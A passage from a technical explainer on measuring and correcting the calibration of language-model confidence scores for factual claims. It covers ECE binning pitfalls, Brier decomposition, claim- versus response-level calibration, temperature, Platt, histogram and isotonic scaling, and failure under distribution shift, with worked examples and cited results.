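If we replaced each score with the fraction of claims in its group that are true, the calibration term would be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.206. That is hardly better than the 0.210 for a constant score, because resolution is low. Claims scored 0.95 are true 76% of the time and claims scored 0.60 are true 60% of the time, so even corrected scores would separate true claims from false ones poorly. The correction would leave the AUROC at 0.58.

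Murphy's formula is exact when every claim in a group has the same score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, recommend a version that also works for continuous scores. They compute the Brier score for the original scores, for recalibrated scores and for a constant score. The drop in Brier score from the original to the recalibrated scores measures miscalibration, and the drop from the constant score to the recalibrated scores measures discrimination. For our 100 claims, this version gives the same results as Murphy's formula.

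Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards a model for giving each claim its own probability. If a claim is true with probability $p$ and gets a score of $s$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $s = p$. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. ECE isn't one, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that predicting the overall accuracy every time is enough to push it towards zero.

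### How the choice of bins changes the result

Real softmax scores can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so whoever measures calibration has to choose where each bin begins and ends. The usual choice is 10 or 15 bins of equal width. This choice can greatly affect the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three very different diagrams.

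Opposite errors can cancel within a wide bin. Suppose 50 claims score 0.82 and 48 of them are true, while another 50 score 0.98 and 42 of them are true. The first group's scores are 0.14 too low, and the second group's are 0.14 too high. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the mean score and the fraction of true claims are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.14.

ECE can also jump when the scores barely change. Suppose half of a set of claims are true and every claim is scored 0.5, so the ECE is 0. If the scores of the true claims rise to 0.501 and those of the false ones fall to 0.499, ten equal bins separate the two groups at the 0.5 boundary, and the ECE becomes 0.499. With nine equal bins, both groups share the middle bin and the ECE is still 0. Błasiok and Nakkiran list this kind of discontinuity among the known flaws of ECE.

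Empty bins are less harmful but easy to misread. Sorting our 100 claims into ten equal-width bins would leave seven empty. Empty bins add nothing to the ECE, and a missing point in the diagram is not evidence that scores in that range would be calibrated. Uneven bins are a bigger problem with post-trained models because so many of their raw scores are close to 1. The top bin may hold most of the claims, while the few claims in lower bins produce points that vary widely by chance.

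Chance also biases ECE upwards. In a small sample, the share of claims in a bin that are true will usually differ slightly from the score, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. These differences go in both directions, but they don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. If the scores in our example had been calibrated, samples with the same bins would still have had an average ECE of about 0.047. Using more bins increases the bias because each bin contains fewer claims. With ten claims in a bin and calibrated scores near 0.80, the average difference is almost 0.10.

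Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They found large measured errors for a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 examples with 15 equal-width bins. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models because chance can only move a bin on the diagonal away from it, whereas a bin far below the diagonal can move nearer or further away, and the two effects roughly balance. Very small ECEs from modest samples therefore deserve some suspicion, as do small differences between them. For example, Abbasli and colleagues report an ECE of 0.022 for their corrected GPT-4o scores on one set of trivia questions and 0.006 on another.

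The ECE may be too low with few bins, because opposite errors may cancel, and too high with many, because of chance. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias increases with the sample size. That number also depends on how the scores are distributed and on the true shape of the curve, which is what we want to find out.

### Better bins, smoothing and consistency bands

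The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of claims, so that crowded regions get narrow bins and sparse regions get wide ones. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins were less biased than equal-width bins. (Tied scores are awkward, though. Splitting the 50 claims scored 0.95 among several bins would be arbitrary.)

Roelofs and colleagues also recommend two estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin, and works best when the scores are nearly calibrated. The other, the sweep, keeps adding equal-count bins until the share true no longer rises from each bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins for which it did. The sweep was better for miscalibrated models. The choice of estimator can also change which method of correcting the scores appears best. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods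 and estimated which was best from curves fitted to the data. Choosing the method with standard ECE matched that estimate for three classifiers, and choosing it with the sweep matched for seven.

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. They assume that the true share of correct claims never falls as the score rises. Their algorithm sorts the claims by score, then merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed share of correct claims falls, repeating until there are no more falls. In our example the shares already rise with the score (0.600, 0.667 and 0.760), so the algorithm merges nothing.

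*Smooth calibration error* does away with hard boundaries. Instead of comparing claims within a bin, Błasiok and Nakkiran take a weighted average of the differences $y_i - s_i$ around each point $t$, with weights $K_\sigma(t, s_i)$ that shrink as the score gets further from $t$:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \bigg|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, s_i)\,(y_i - s_i)\bigg|\,dt.$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how far the smoothing reaches. Their rule is to choose the $\sigma$ that equals the resulting error, so there is nothing left to tune. For the claims scored 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth error is only about 0.02, and no choice of bins affects it. It helps to check which formula a paper uses, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another measure also called "smooth ECE" and a third called "smooth calibration error".

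Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, favour plots of cumulative differences, which need neither bins nor a smoothing width. With claims sorted by score, the plot shows the running total of score minus outcome, divided by the number of claims. In our example the total is 0 after the claims scored 0.60, 0.040 after those scored 0.80 and 0.135 at the end. The plot climbs steeply over score ranges where over-confidence is severe.

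These refinements may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary binned ECE with a smoothed version on pretrained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. With thousands of checked claims, binned ECE is probably good enough to tell 0.05 from 0.40, but it is much less reliable for ranking two methods at 0.02 and 0.03.

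*Consistency bands* show whether a distance from the diagonal could be due to chance. To draw one, we assume that the scores are calibrated, simulate many sets of outcomes from them, and mark the range around the diagonal that contains, say, 90% of the results. If our scores were calibrated, at least 90% of samples would have 8 to 16 true claims at 0.60, 20 to 27 at 0.80, and 45 to 50 at 0.95. The checker found 12, 20 and 38, so the gap at 0.80 could be due to chance, but the gap at 0.95 is far too large. *Confidence bands* are instead drawn around the observed curve and estimate where the true curve lies. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that both kinds of band assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. Claims from the same response often break this assumption, which makes the bands too narrow.

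### A low ECE does not make scores informative

The forecaster who gives every claim 0.76 when 76% are true has an ECE of 0, but also a resolution of 0. A model can get a low ECE even if its scores aren't based on the overall share of true claims, provided most claims are true. When 97% of claims are true and every one scores 0.99, the ECE is only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* lists this as a limitation of the measure.

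Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, show how far calibration and discrimination can come apart in real models. They gave 15 post-trained models about 21,000 multiple-choice questions in two phrasings each, and used the softmax probability of the chosen letter as the score. Most of the models were clearly over-confident, with scores above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. Here are six of the 15, with calibration error measured over ten equal-count bins:

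| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.384 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 59% | 0.225 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.125 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.092 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.167 | 0.842 |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models and the lowest AUROC. It was right 29% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.078, so its average score can't have been much above 0.37. It was mostly guessing and its scores were suitably low, but they were almost useless for telling which guesses were right. GPT-4o had twice the calibration error and the best AUROC.

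Across the 15 models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.81) and hardly at all with calibration error (−0.07). Plaut and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their scores will predict correctness better but won't be better calibrated. Mixtral 8x7B and SOLAR 10.7B were exceptions, with AUROCs of only about 0.60 even though they got more than two thirds of the questions right. I would also be careful about extrapolating from 15 models in a few families, none of them a reasoning model. Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as its predecessor but had little more than half the calibration error, which suggests that calibration depends a lot on the details of training.

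Plaut and colleagues also used the ranking and just 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold below which a model should decline to answer. They gave one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus two for a wrong answer. With the threshold, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 2.5 to 27.9 points per hundred questions. GPT-4o, which had fewer errors to avoid, improved from 59.9 to 61.4.

### Calibration by claim and by response

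For long answers, an ECE also depends on whether each claim or the whole response counts as a single prediction. So far we have measured *calibration by claim*. *Calibration by response* requires that responses scored 0.80 have, on average, 80% of their claims true. A response's score may be the mean of its claim scores or a separate score for the whole text.

Scores can be perfectly calibrated by response but badly miscalibrated by claim. Suppose every response has ten claims. Five score 0.95, of which three are true, and five score 0.45, of which four are true. The mean score is 0.70 and 70% of the claims are true, so the ECE by response is 0. But the ECE by claim is 0.35, and the claims with higher scores are less likely to be true. Over-confidence in the first five claims cancels under-confidence in the other five, as can also happen within a wide bin.

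*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found a milder form of this in biographies and other long answers from seven open-weight models. The researchers split each answer into claims, scored the claims by five methods and averaged the scores for each response. In the full results for three smaller models, ECE was higher by claim than by response in 41 of 45 comparisons, and in the other four the difference was less than 0.01. For biographies by Mistral-7B, P(True) had an ECE of 0.302 by claim and 0.160 by response. When the prompt for P(True) included the context of each claim, the figures were 0.248 and 0.083.

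The paper's Brier scores can't be compared fairly between claims and responses, although they show an even larger difference. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, a score based on agreement among samples had a Brier score of 0.178 by claim and 0.033 by response. A claim's outcome is 0 or 1, while a response's outcome is a share such as 0.7, which is much easier for a score to come close to. The Brier score would therefore be lower by response even if the calibration were the same.

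Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, also argue that calibration by fact is the stricter test, and cite Llama-2-7b as a model that looks well calibrated only by response. On one set of long answers, its stated confidences had an error of 0.211 by fact and 0.142 by response. The overall evidence is weaker, because across five models and two datasets, stated confidences had the higher error by fact in five of ten cases and by response in the other five. Their "fact-level" ECE is also something of a misnomer, because it averages the facts in each response before sorting the responses into bins, so errors can still cancel within a response. It also multiplies each fact's correctness by its relevance to the question, so a true but irrelevant fact counts as an error if its confidence is high.

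More usefully, Yuan and colleagues found that the single confidences models gave for whole responses were distributed much like the *highest* fact confidence in each response, and were generally higher than the average fact confidence. A response with one very safe fact and nine doubtful ones could therefore get a high confidence score.

Later researchers seem to have accepted the case for scoring claims instead of whole responses without repeating the comparison on newer models. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, trains a model to express uncertainty about each claim because a score for the whole response cannot capture it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares claims with sentences and reports lower error for claims. For biographies by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, stated confidences had ECEs of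 0.09 to 0.23 by claim and 0.28 to 0.48 by sentence. A likely reason is that one false detail can make an otherwise true sentence false, and the models didn't lower their confidence enough to allow for that. Smaller units therefore don't always make a model look worse, and an ECE means little unless the reader knows which unit was scored.

Measuring by claim also shows where in a response the scores go wrong, which a single figure for the whole answer would miss. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks with long answers whose parts can be checked against known solutions. The ECE of raw mean probabilities was about 0.2 near the beginning of an answer and above 0.5 near the end.

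Claims are harder to check than multiple-choice answers, and mistakes in checking can look like over-confidence. Suppose claims scored 0.95 are perfectly calibrated, but the checker gets 5% of verdicts wrong, whether the claim is true or false. The share marked true will be $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$, so the scores will appear over-confident by 4.5 percentage points. Splitting a response into claims also introduces errors. When Abbasli and colleagues inspected 50 examples by hand, they found extraction errors in roughly 8% to 12% of claims, such as two assertions joined into one or a claim that made no sense without its context.

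## How do temperature scaling and other methods correct the scores?

Once someone has checked a batch of claims, we can use the verdicts to correct the scores as well as to evaluate them. Every method below learns a rule for turning a raw score into a corrected one, without changing the model. Temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling fits two, while histogram binning and isotonic regression can fit many more, which makes their rules more flexible.

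### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Take the claim from the first section, with a logit of 5.00 for "True" and 2.06 for "False". Dividing by 2.4 gives 2.08 and 0.86, and the probability of "True" falls from 0.95 to 0.77. With two labels only the difference between the logits matters, so a claim with raw score $p$ gets the corrected score

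$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This formula needs only the probability. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that using log probabilities gives exactly the same result as using the original logits. Temperature scaling raises the odds to the power $1/T$. With $T = 2.4$, a score of 0.95, which means odds of 19 to 1, is corrected to odds of $19^{1/2.4} \approx 3.4$ to 1.

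A temperature above 1 moves the logit towards 0 and the score towards 0.5, so it lowers scores above 0.5 and raises scores below 0.5. At $T = 2.4$, for example, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.29. A temperature below 1 moves scores away from 0.5, and $T = 1$ changes nothing. No positive temperature moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature makes a single prediction more uncertain by practically every common measure, including entropy, for any number of labels. They also warn that averages over many predictions can behave differently. For example, two claims scored 0.99 and 0.10 average 0.545. At $T = 2.4$ the scores become 0.87 and 0.29, and the average rises to 0.58.

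Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 multiplied the logits of binary forecasts by a number $\beta = 1/T$ to test their calibration. If the best-fitting $\beta$ was between 0 and 1, Cox concluded that the probabilities "vary too much". In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularized temperature scaling as a correction for neural networks.

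### Fitting the temperature to checked claims

The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the log loss on claims that someone has checked and that played no part in training the model. With $y_i = 1$ for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the loss is

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log s_{T,i} + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_{T,i})\Big].$$

For the 100 claims in the previous section, the loss is 0.719 at $T=1$, 0.606 at $T=2$, 0.603 at $T=2.4$ and 0.606 again at $T=3$. The minimum is at about 2.4, which gives these corrected scores:

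| Raw score | Claims | Share true | Corrected score | Corrected score minus share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.542 | −0.058 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 0.667 | 0.641 | −0.026 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.760 | 0.773 | +0.013 |

The ECE falls from 0.135 to 0.026. Most of the over-confidence is gone, but the claims scored 0.60, which were calibrated before, are now under-confident by almost 6 percentage points. A single temperature shrinks every logit in the same proportion, and the claims scored 0.95 have the most influence on the fit because they are the most numerous and have the largest logits.

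Mattei and Loureiro interpret the minimum as the temperature at which the actual log loss equals the log loss we would expect if the corrected scores were the true probabilities. With the raw scores, the expected loss is 0.384, but the actual loss is 0.719. At the best temperature, both are 0.603.

The fit does not make the average score equal the share of true claims. Here the corrected scores average 0.687, although 70% of the claims are true. Mattei and Loureiro also describe a rule that chooses $T$ so that the two match. For our claims, it gives $T \approx 2.2$ and a slightly higher ECE of 0.031. Someone who mainly wants to average the scores might reasonably prefer this rule.

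The minimum is easy to find because the log loss is a convex function of $\beta$, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. But if every checked claim with a score above 0.5 is true and every one below 0.5 is false, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, which pushes all scores toward 0 or 1. This can happen by chance in a very small sample. If we check ten claims scored 0.95, of a kind that is true 76% of the time, there is a 6% chance that all ten are true. The fit then pushes their scores toward 1, which makes the over-confidence as bad as it can be. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \geq 1$ or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

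The opposite problem arises when all the scores are above 0.5 but most of the claims are false. If the scores are identical, the loss keeps falling as $T$ grows, and every score approaches 0.5, which is still too high. For example, CodeLlama's programs scored around 0.95 although only about 7% of them worked, and no temperature could have brought those scores below 0.5.

### The sampling temperature is a different setting

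Many chat and programming interfaces let users set a "temperature", typically between 0 and 2. This sampling temperature enters the same formula as the one we fitted above, but it changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token, and so it changes the text. The fitted temperature only rescales the scores of claims that already exist. Most users choose the sampling temperature by taste, to make the text more varied or more predictable, although researchers sometimes fit it to questions with known answers.

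Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature at every step can make the whole text less uncertain, even though raising the temperature of a single token's distribution always makes that token more uncertain. Their toy model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is 1 with probability only 0.01. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes an initial 0 more common, and the token after a 0 is almost certain, so the entropy of the pair falls from 1.077 to 1.053.

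### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds an intercept. The corrected score is

$$s = \sigma\big(a \operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ again minimise the log loss on checked claims. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

For the 100 claims, the fit gives $a \approx 0.294$ and $b \approx 0.286$, and the corrected scores are 0.600, 0.667 and 0.760, within 0.001 of the observed shares. The slope $a$ is equivalent to a temperature of 3.4, which shrinks the logits more than before, and the intercept $b$ then raises them all by the same amount. The fit is this close partly by luck, because the logits of the three observed shares (0.41, 0.69 and 1.15) lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the raw logits. On any data, though, the intercept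 guarantees that the average corrected score of the claims used for fitting equals the share of those claims that are true.

The intercept is most useful for scores that have no natural midpoint. A P(True) of 0.5 means that the model gives both verdicts the same probability, so there is some reason to leave that score unchanged. A geometric mean of token probabilities has no neutral value, and an intercept can lower a score of 0.95 to 0.07 if that fits the data.

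This freedom is a drawback for scores outside the range of the data. None of the 100 checked claims scored below 0.60, so we have no evidence for how to correct lower scores. Our Platt fit would still correct a score of 0.30 to 0.51, which changes a claim from probably false to slightly more likely true than false. Temperature scaling would correct the same score to 0.41.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all corrections that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes which label is most probable. With two labels, the Platt score equals 0.5 where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = -b/a$, so if $b$ is not 0, any claim with a logit between 0 and $-b/a$ switches labels. Whether this is harmful depends on the model, because if it labels claims "True" far too often, some of those labels should switch.

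### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. We sort the checked claims into bins by raw score, and each new claim's corrected score is the share of true claims in its bin. With ten equal-width bins, each of our three raw scores falls in its own bin, and the corrected scores are 0.600, 0.667 and 0.760. The ECE on these claims is then exactly 0, because the method copies the shares it is compared with. We therefore need new claims to test how well it works.

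The result also depends on how the bins are chosen. Two bins with 50 claims each would put the claims scored 0.60 and 0.80 together and give both 0.64. A single bin would give every claim 0.70. Narrow bins produce noisy corrections because they contain few claims. A bin with no checked claims, such as the one for our new claim scored 0.30, produces no correction.

Noise can even reverse the order of the groups. Suppose 15 of the 20 claims scored 0.60 had been true instead of 12. Histogram binning would correct 0.60 to 0.75 and 0.80 to 0.667, so the claims with the lower raw score would get the higher corrected score. If the underlying shares of true claims are 0.60 and 0.667, this kind of reversal will occur in about three in ten samples of this size.

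Isotonic regression prevents such inversions. It uses the same merging procedure that Dimitriadis and colleagues use to choose the bins of a reliability diagram, and gives each claim the share of true claims in its merged group. The result fits the outcomes with the smallest squared error of any step function that never falls as the raw score rises. Our table needs no merging, so isotonic regression gives the same three values as histogram binning. In the variant with 15 true claims, it would merge the two lower groups and give all 50 of their claims a score of 0.70.

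Isotonic regression's typical failure is extreme scores at the ends of the range. When all the raw scores are different, it gives the highest-scoring checked claim a corrected score of exactly 1 if that claim is true, and the lowest-scoring one exactly 0 if it is false. If 76% of the claims near the top are true, there is a 76% chance that some future claims will get a corrected score of 1. If even one of those claims is false, its log loss is infinite.

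Preventing inversions is a mistake if the raw scores rank claims in the wrong order. In the previous section's example of ten-claim responses, the claims scored 0.95 were true 60% of the time and those scored 0.45 were true 80% of the time. Given enough data, histogram binning would correct these scores to 0.60 and 0.80. Isotonic regression would give all the claims 0.70, and temperature scaling would still give the less accurate group the higher score.

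### How many checked claims does each method need?

To compare the methods fairly, we need their errors on new claims. Suppose the true shares are 0.600, 0.667 and 0.760, and we fit each method to a fresh sample with the same mix of scores. The table gives the approximate average gap between the corrected score and the true share, weighted as in ECE. For the raw scores, this gap is 0.135.

| Method | Fitted on 100 checked claims | Fitted on 1,000 checked claims |
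|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Platt scaling | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Histogram binning | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With 100 checked claims, all three methods remove more than half of the error, and temperature scaling, the simplest, does best. With 1,000, it does worst, because its remaining error comes mostly from the poor fit at 0.60, which more data can't fix. The errors of Platt scaling and histogram binning are almost entirely due to chance and shrink as the sample grows. Isotonic regression would do slightly better than histogram binning with 100 claims because it removes inversions. These figures depend on the example, which suits Platt scaling unusually well and has only three distinct scores. With hundreds of distinct scores, histogram binning and isotonic regression would need more data.

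A temperature fitted to 100 claims is quite uncertain. Its standard error gives a range of roughly 1.9 to 3.3, and over that range a score of 0.95 is corrected to between 0.82 and 0.71. So it makes little sense to report the temperature to two decimal places.

### Temperatures fitted to recent models

The temperature of 2.4 in our example is modest compared with some that researchers have fitted to real models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six open-weight post-trained models whether pieces of content were unsafe and should be flagged. The roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful, came from seven existing safety benchmarks. The score was the softmax probability of the "flag" label against the "do not flag" label, much like P(True). Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, used the other half to measure the ECE of the model's confidence in its own verdict, and repeated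 this for 20 random splits.

| Model | Accuracy | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Every temperature is well above 1, so all six models were over-confident. Scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9.0, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.58, and 0.999 becomes 0.68.

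Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after scaling, more than twice that of any other model, probably because temperature scaling has no intercept. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its logits were strongly biased towards "flag" and almost all its errors were false flags. Before scaling, its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Dividing by a temperature weakens both verdicts equally and can't correct this bias. Platt scaling could, but it would change some of the verdicts. Hu did not test this.

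In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) applied temperatures to another kind of yes-or-no claim, that one variable directly causes another. They saved the logits of "Yes" and "No" and rescaled them without running the models again. Higher temperatures lowered both the ECE and the Brier score of Gemma-4-31B, but had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B, whose ECE was already lower. Two large models may therefore need different corrections on the same task.

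The best temperature also depends on the kind of score, so temperatures from different studies can be hard to compare. The most extreme recent example is in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, where Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for right answers and had it state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. On questions from medical licensing exams, the best temperature was about 47.9. Scaling narrowed the range of the model's confidences from 0.5–1.0 to 0.50–0.62.

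The model was certainly over-confident, but how far the temperature of 47.9 is above 1 depends heavily on a rounding convention. At this temperature, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.515 and a stated 0.99 becomes 0.524, so nearly all of the band belongs to answers that the model stated with a confidence of 1. The logit of 1 is infinite and stays infinite when divided by 47.9, so a program has to replace 1 with a slightly smaller number. A corrected score of 0.62 implies a replacement of about $1 - 10^{-10}$. If the replacement had been 0.999, a temperature of 14 would have given the same answers a score of 0.62. Histogram binning avoids this problem for stated percentages, which tend to take a few round values.

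Each of these studies drew its fitting and test claims from the same sources. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not transfer to another.

### Why a temperature cannot repair a poor ranking

Temperature scaling keeps the claims in the same order, whatever the temperature. A claim with a higher raw score also has a higher logit, dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. In our example the AUROC therefore stays at 0.58, and a fact-checker with time for only the 20 lowest-scoring claims would check the same 20.

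Every threshold on the corrected scores therefore has an equivalent on the raw scores. With $T = 2.4$, accepting claims with a corrected score of at least 0.70 is the same as accepting those with a raw score of at least 0.88. The correction is still useful because it changes what people can conclude from a threshold. A reader who accepted only claims with a raw score of at least 0.90 would accept 50 of the 100 claims, 12 of them false. No corrected score is above 0.78, so the corrected scores would show the reader that no group of claims in this batch is reliable enough.

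Hu's results illustrate that models with similar calibration can differ in how well their scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. After temperature scaling, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B had similar calibration errors of 0.037 and 0.048. Hu then calculated what would happen if humans reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident. Among the items left to the model, the error rate would fall from 17% to 8% for Gemma but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo, with or without scaling.

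Luo and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of the answers to the medical questions would be right. Only 66.6% of the answers that the model stated with full confidence were right, so no threshold was high enough. Temperature scaling lowered the score of these answers to 0.62, but the share that were right was still 66.6%.

Training the model to rank its answers better did help. Luo and colleagues replaced the reward with one that gives a larger bonus for a right answer, and a larger penalty for a wrong one, when the answer's confidence ranks higher among the other answers in the batch. The retrained model met the target on new questions, with an accuracy of 78.9%, but to do so it answered only 3.0% of them. That is about 38 of 1,273 questions, so the accuracy is a rough estimate.

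Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the order of claims by their probability of being true. Unlike temperature scaling, however, it can change their order by *confidence in the verdict*, the larger of $s$ and $1-s$. Suppose two claims have raw scores of 0.12 and 0.82. The model is more confident in its verdict on the first (88% "False") than on the second (82% "True"). An intercept of 1 with a slope of 1 raises the scores to 0.27 and 0.93, which makes the model more confident in the second verdict.

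Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the order of the scores only when each score comes from a choice between two labels. With more labels, the effect of a temperature also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other labels. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, and the four options of another 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01. The model is slightly more confident in its answer to the first question. At $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.38 and 0.44, which reverses the order. The top probability falls further in the first question because three other options had substantial probability, compared with only one in the second.

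A temperature can change even more if it acts on every token while the model writes. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted a single temperature to the token logits of three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers per question at that temperature, grouped them by meaning, and computed the confidence in each meaning from group sizes, token probabilities or both. The temperature affects which answers appear and how often, so it can improve the ranking as well as the calibration.

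Lamb and colleagues compared the single fitted temperature with two fixed temperatures (1.0 and 0.5) and two more elaborate corrections. One was a version of Platt scaling with its own slope and intercept for every token in the vocabulary. The other was a small additional network that chose a new temperature at each position in the text. They ranked the answers by the entropy of the confidences across meanings, which is low when nearly all the confidence is in one meaning. They computed the confidences in four ways on three sets of questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B the fitted temperature had the best AUROC in 11 of these 12 comparisons. With confidences based on group size alone, the fitted temperature had an AUROC of 0.780 on questions about a given passage, compared with 0.569 for a temperature of 1.0, 0.665 for Platt scaling and 0.579 for the network. The methods were much closer on trivia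 questions, with 0.853 for the fitted temperature and 0.843 for the network.

Lamb and colleagues explain the result this way: most tokens in an answer carry little of its meaning, and a method that can adjust each token separately can lower its loss by fitting those filler tokens without improving the confidence in the answer. This is plausible, and a simple shortage of data can't be the cause, since they had about 60,000 questions for fitting. But they trained the two elaborate methods with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the single temperature, so some of the difference may come from the training settings. The temperature also affects which answer the model gives, so the AUROCs are computed on somewhat different sets of right and wrong answers.

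## When does a fitted correction fail on new claims?

A fitted correction makes scores right on average over the claims somebody checked. It works on new claims only if they resemble the checked ones, and one person's questions are rarely a random sample of everyone's.

Suppose half of the checked claims are easy and half are hard. Easy claims are true 90% of the time and hard ones 60%, but all have a corrected score of 0.75. Overall, 75% are true, so the scores are calibrated and the ECE is 0, even though they are 15 percentage points too low for easy claims and 15 points too high for hard ones. A response with 20 hard claims has an average score of 0.75, which implies that 15 are true, but the expected number is 12. Neither checking more claims from the same mixture nor using a more flexible correction would help, since any rule based only on the score gives easy and hard claims the same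 corrected score.

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) reports that LLaMA-65B, an older open-weight model, had a lower ECE on all 57 MMLU subjects combined than on most of the individual subjects. In another example, a mixture of five subjects had an ECE of 0.02, but the error for virology alone was 250% higher. This happens partly because pooling lets opposite errors cancel, so with the same bins, the ECE of a mixture can never exceed the weighted average of its parts' ECEs. Small subjects also have inflated ECEs by chance, although Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a dataset with larger groups.

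The problem also affects individual claims in long answers. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, corrected the scores of claims in machine-written biographies. The standard methods worked well over the whole collection but failed for particular groups of people, defined by attributes such as sex.

### A change in the share of true claims

Take the 100 checked claims from the earlier sections, of which 70% were true. Histogram binning corrected their raw scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.600, 0.667 and 0.760. Now suppose the model writes about more obscure people and only 50% of its claims are true, but true claims get the same spread of raw scores as before, and so do false ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of truth at every score are multiplied by

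$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.7/0.3} \approx 0.43.$$

Claims with a corrected score of 0.76 used to have odds of 3.17 to 1 of being true. Their odds are now 1.36 to 1, so only 58% of them are true and the score is 18 percentage points too high.

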